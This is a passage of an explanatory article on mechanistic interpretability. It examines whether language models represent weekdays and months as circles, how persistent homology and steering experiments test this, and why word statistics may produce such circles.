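For the head-direction recordings described earlier, Grande and Meilă found that the tracked direction had a coefficient close to 1. They then withheld the direction and chose seven cells whose preferred directions covered the circle. Seven cells have 360 possible cyclic orders, ignoring rotations and reversals, and CIRCOL selected the correct one. In simulations of ethanol molecules, CIRCOL matched each of two loops to a different angle of rotation about a chemical bond.

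The seven days of the week also have 360 cyclic orders, so the same test suits them. If the model's arrangement were unrelated to the calendar, the true order would rank first with probability 1/360.

CIRCOL needs a strong H1 signal, and its supporting theorem assumes noise-free points on a smooth shape, with ever more neighbours per point as the sample grows. Activations may satisfy neither condition. CIRCOL can also select only from the analyst's list of variables, so if the true variable is missing, it may select a poor substitute. The report should therefore include the coefficient and energy along with the name of the selected variable.

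A loop can represent a variable that is not cyclic. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict video frames of a car in a valley. The car's position runs along a line from a wall to a goal, yet the average activations for successive positions formed a closed curve. The network gave similar activations to the images at the two ends, which are both visually distinctive. An analyst who assumed that the loop stood for an angle would look for the wrong kind of variable.

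### How researchers found the weekday circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found circles for weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B without computing barcodes. They grouped the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary by cosine similarity, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the principal components. In layer 7 of GPT-2, the days, the months and the years of the twentieth century each appeared in order around a circle.

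They also scored 1,000 groups by how hard it was to split their two-dimensional plots into independent or separately active parts. The three circular groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components, because the first measured how strongly the features were active. Including the first component makes the shape closer to a cone than a ring. A filled cone has no hole, so its barcode might contain no long H1 bar.

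Setlur computed barcodes to try to automate this search in *Finding Multidimensional Feature Manifolds Using Persistent Homology*. For each group of GPT-2 features, Setlur kept 20 principal components and scored how far the longest H1 bar stood out from the rest. The search did not recover the weekday or month circles. One group with significant scores mostly responded to the beginnings of truncated texts, especially words starting with "E".

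Setlur suspects that the sample of one million tokens and the ready-made autoencoder caused the failure. This is plausible because no group was clearly devoted to weekdays, so the failure is weak evidence against barcodes. Separately, the significance test compares each group's score with those of other groups, so about one group in 20 will have a p-value below 0.05 even if none contains a real loop.

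### A ring, or seven clusters in a circle?

A circle of weekdays could be a continuous ring, with late Monday night lying between Monday and Tuesday, or seven separate clusters. Both give a long H1 bar, but their H0 deaths differ. The table compares the two cases for 700 activations on a circle of radius 1.

| Arrangement | Finite H0 deaths | H1 bar |
|---|---|---|
| Seven tight clusters of 100 | 693 near 0, six near 0.87 | 0.87 to 1.95 |
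| Ring filled at even intervals | 699 near 0.009 | 0.009 to 1.74 |

In the clustered cloud, the loop is born at about the same scale as the last six merges, far above the typical H0 death. In the filled ring, it is born near the typical H0 death. If the 700 points are scattered at random around the ring, the largest gap averages about seven times the mean gap, so the loop is born at about 0.06, still far below the clustered cloud's 0.87.

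Noise can hide this difference. If unrelated variation puts two prompts for the same day 2.5 apart, as in the noisy circle described earlier, the 693 small deaths move to about 2.5 and the six large ones to only 2.65. Averaging the prompts for each day removes the noise, but the seven averages look the same whether or not any points lay between them.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, faced this problem with ordinary web text. They used splines, principal components and sensitivity measures instead of barcodes. They took 49,678 excerpts from a large collection, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday, and projected the last token's activations into the weekday plane. Activations for the same day were scattered about their centre by 0.65 of the ring's radius, so two of them typically lay about 0.92 radii apart. Neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart,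 and the plot looked like a filled cloud.

They then replaced the final weekday of each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions. This removes any shift that the preceding text causes equally in all seven days. The scatter fell to 0.23, and seven clusters appeared with few points between them. The context had mostly shifted the whole circle without rotating it. The same subtraction would be useful before computing a barcode.

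Every excerpt names one of seven days, though, so filling the gaps between days requires new prompts, as with the horseshoe. Engels and colleagues saw nothing between neighbouring days in their plots, so they tried phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In layer 30 of Mistral, the early phrase lay nearer to Sunday and the late one nearer to Tuesday. They took this as evidence that the circle can represent continuous time.

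Gupta and colleagues repeated the test in Llama-3.1-8B with clock times, using prompts of the form "It was {time} on {day}." The shifts were in the expected direction but never exceeded 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. If the angle tracked time evenly through the day, with noon at the centre of each cluster, midnight would be about 26° from it. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", produced shifts of similar size. Nearly all the variation between hours, 99.8%, lay outside the weekday plane.

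They also steered activations to see whether the small shift mattered. For prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they moved the weekday's activation up to halfway towards a neighbouring day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about one minute. A step of the same length in the off-plane direction that separates early from late times moved the predicted hour 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, so the model does represent time of day, but in a different direction.

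Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", moved activations towards the centre of the circle as the stated odds became more even. At even odds, their average distance from the centre was 21–27% smaller than when the prompt was certain, but they were no farther in angle from the nearest day, so they did not fill the gaps between days. Averaging the activations could hide this, because if half lie near Monday and half near Tuesday, their mean lies between the two, where there are no activations. Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem by analysing the two groups separately.

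Together these results favour seven clusters. But continuity is hard to find in weekdays, because the language has seven names for them and none for the points between. Colour, which the group suggests testing next, has no such gaps.

### Changing the activation and watching the output

The strongest evidence that a model uses a representation comes from changing it while the model runs. Engels and colleagues asked models 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is", one for each combination of day and offset, and 144 similar questions about months.

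| Model | Weekdays, correct out of 49 | Months, correct out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing among the valid names would give about 7 and 12 correct answers, so GPT-2 can't do the arithmetic even though it has the circles. A circle alone is therefore not evidence of an ability.

For the two larger models, the group fitted a plane in which the days lay on a circle. They moved the activation of the named day to another day's position on that circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. They also tried positions all over the plane, including ones that no real prompt produces, and found that Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle around the circle.

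These experiments show that the plane encodes the day and that the model uses this information, but not whether the circular order matters. If the seven days were scattered over the plane in a random order, moving an activation from Monday's position to Thursday's would still change the answer. Showing that the model uses the loop requires evidence that something it does depends on moving around the loop.

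Wurgaft and colleagues tested the effect of moving activations along the circle. In layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, they averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer, giving one point per day, and drew a smooth curve through the seven points, again without using barcodes. They then moved activations from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line, and recorded the probability the model gave each day.

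Probability passed smoothly from each day to the next along the curve, but along the straight line it jumped between days that are not neighbours. This is because the straight line can pass close to the centre, which is equally far from all seven days. On an evenly spaced circle of radius 1, the line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 of the centre. The outputs' total deviation from those the model gives without intervention was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the line for weekdays, and 0.36 and 1.09 for months.

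They also drew a curve through the model's average output probabilities for the seven answers. For weekdays, distances along this output curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the activation curve and 0.89 with straight-line distances between activations. When they searched for activations that would produce a smooth sequence of outputs, the activations they found lay much closer to the activation curve than to the straight line.

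This is good evidence that the arrangement of activations matches the arrangement of outputs. It isn't specific to loops, because curved paths also work better than straight ones for letters of the alphabet and people's ages, which lie on open curves. It also doesn't show that points between the days have a meaning, because the researchers drew the curve through those points themselves.

The choice of layer also matters. Layer 28 is close to the output, so a small change in the activation there changes the probabilities slightly and fairly directly. Gupta and colleagues drew a similar curve at layer 2 and moved activations around it at constant speed. The output barely changed near each day's position on the curve and changed rapidly in between. When they repeated the experiment at layer 28, the output changed more smoothly.

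To map this, they measured how strongly a tiny change at layer 2, in any direction, alters the activation at layer 28. Sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day, which extended inwards and outwards from the circle like the spokes of a wheel. Earlier studies had found low sensitivity where real activations occur, so the pattern again suggests seven separate states. Part of the pattern came from the scores the model gives to the seven weekday names as possible next words, but a weaker version remained when they excluded those names. They acknowledge that low sensitivity may not reliably indicate where real activations lie.

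The clock-time experiment is a good template for testing any loop. It changed the activation well before the output, measured a quantity that should depend on the variable the loop is thought to represent, and compared movement along the loop with steps of equal length in other directions, including a random one. Without that comparison, a change in output may mean only that the model reacts to any large disturbance.

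### Arithmetic that doesn't go round the circle

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. Small networks trained on modular addition instead add angles on circles, which here would mean turning halfway round the circle of months.

The group looked for small subspaces whose contents they could copy from one prompt's run into another's with a predictable effect on the answer. At the last token, such subspaces held the starting month and the offset just before the neurons of layer 18, and the answer just after them. The answers didn't form a recoverable circle at that token until layers 22 to 25, so the model had combined its inputs before the circle appeared.

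Copying activations between tasks gave more direct evidence. When the group copied activations in the relevant subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". For months, this kind of copying worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly on its own. Copying from a months question into an addition prompt produced the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases and never produced a month. Month questions with sums of 9 and 21 both have the answer September, but after copying they led to different numbers, so the copied activations must have carried more than a position on a 12-month circle.

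The model's mistakes fit this account. It answered 82% of the month questions correctly when offsets were at most one full cycle, and most of its errors were on questions that passed the end of the cycle, such as two months after December. Sums above 12 need extra work if the model adds first and converts afterwards, whereas on a circle the step from December to January is like any other.

The model does use circles in the addition itself, but they have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, instead of 7 or 12. The addition relied mostly on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's total. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's other neurons cut it only to 86%. Like the other weekday studies that used interventions, this one relied on fitted planes, not barcodes. A barcode of the month activations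 could have found the visible circle and missed the circles the model uses for addition.

These results are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues, who changed the activation of the named day or month in early layers. The model may use the circle in those layers to pass on which month the question named, then add by other means. Feucht and colleagues studied one model and only questions that add forwards, so the circle might still be needed in other models or for questions such as how many months separate July from September.

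### Circles from word statistics

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circle to the training text, which would explain why it is there even if the model doesn't need it for arithmetic. How often two months appear together in the text depends only on how far apart they are in the year, so January and March appear together about as often as June and August.

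In a table of such frequencies, each row is the row above it shifted by one place, with the last entry moved to the front. Every table of this kind has sine and cosine waves as its principal patterns. If the strongest pair completes one cycle per year, using the two waves as coordinates puts month j at the angle 360° × j/12, so the months form a circle in calendar order. Karkada and colleagues prove that this symmetry governs the geometry of word-embedding models, which learn one vector per word from such frequencies, and find that their predictions match large language models.

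The circle remained even when they removed every sentence that named two months. They attribute this to a hidden variable that affects many words at once, such as the season. "Snow" can link December to January even if the two months never appear in the same sentence.

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from a different experiment. They recorded which words occur in each text and trained models to compress these records into fewer dimensions than there are words. Words that tend to occur together formed clusters and cycles like those in language models, especially when training penalised large weights.

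So a model trained on ordinary text is likely to have a circle of months, as GPT-2 does, whether or not it ever reasons about the calendar. The circle is still real, and a later layer may well use it. But finding it isn't evidence that the model does a particular calculation, because the statistics of the text already predict the circle.

### Loops in written reasoning

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models via Topological Data Analysis*, computed barcodes and interpreted the loops without any of these tests. They studied the reasoning that language models write out before answering. A separate program turned each step into a vector, and they added information about the step's place in the chain, tree or graph of reasoning. The points they analyzed are therefore not activations of the model that did the reasoning.

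They read H1 loops as logical redundancy or circular reasoning, and suggest that a long-lasting loop may be a "formal logical closure", a path that follows the rules of logic but lacks meaningful content. One example plans a free day in six steps. It states the problem, considers studying, exercising and relaxing in turn, compares them, and settles on a mixture. Its barcode contains one loop, which they interpret as repeated weighing of the three options.

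A null model would have been easy to supply. Four points have an H1 bar exactly when their two longest distances share no point and so form the diagonals of a loop. If the six distances among the points come in random order, this happens one time in five. Six steps contain 15 sets of four, although other steps can fill some of the resulting loops. One loop among six steps is therefore unremarkable. The distances in this example also depended equally on the steps' meaning and their position in the tree, so the branching that the loop supposedly reveals was already part of the input.

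Over whole datasets, reasoning organised as a graph had more loops than a plain chain and was usually more accurate. On one set of school mathematics problems, graph reasoning averaged 0.70 loops per problem with 79% accuracy, while chain reasoning averaged 0.08 loops with 67% accuracy. Graph reasoning also explores more steps, and more points generally give more loops. Li and colleagues report that loops predict accuracy less well than the length of the text or the time taken, and say that a long-lasting loop may be only a "closed arrangement" of vectors.

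To support interpreting a loop as circular reasoning, the group would need to show that the steps around it depend on one another in a circle. Human readers could judge this without knowing which steps formed the loop. The group could also rewrite a circular argument as a non-circular one, keeping its length and vocabulary, and check whether the loop disappears.
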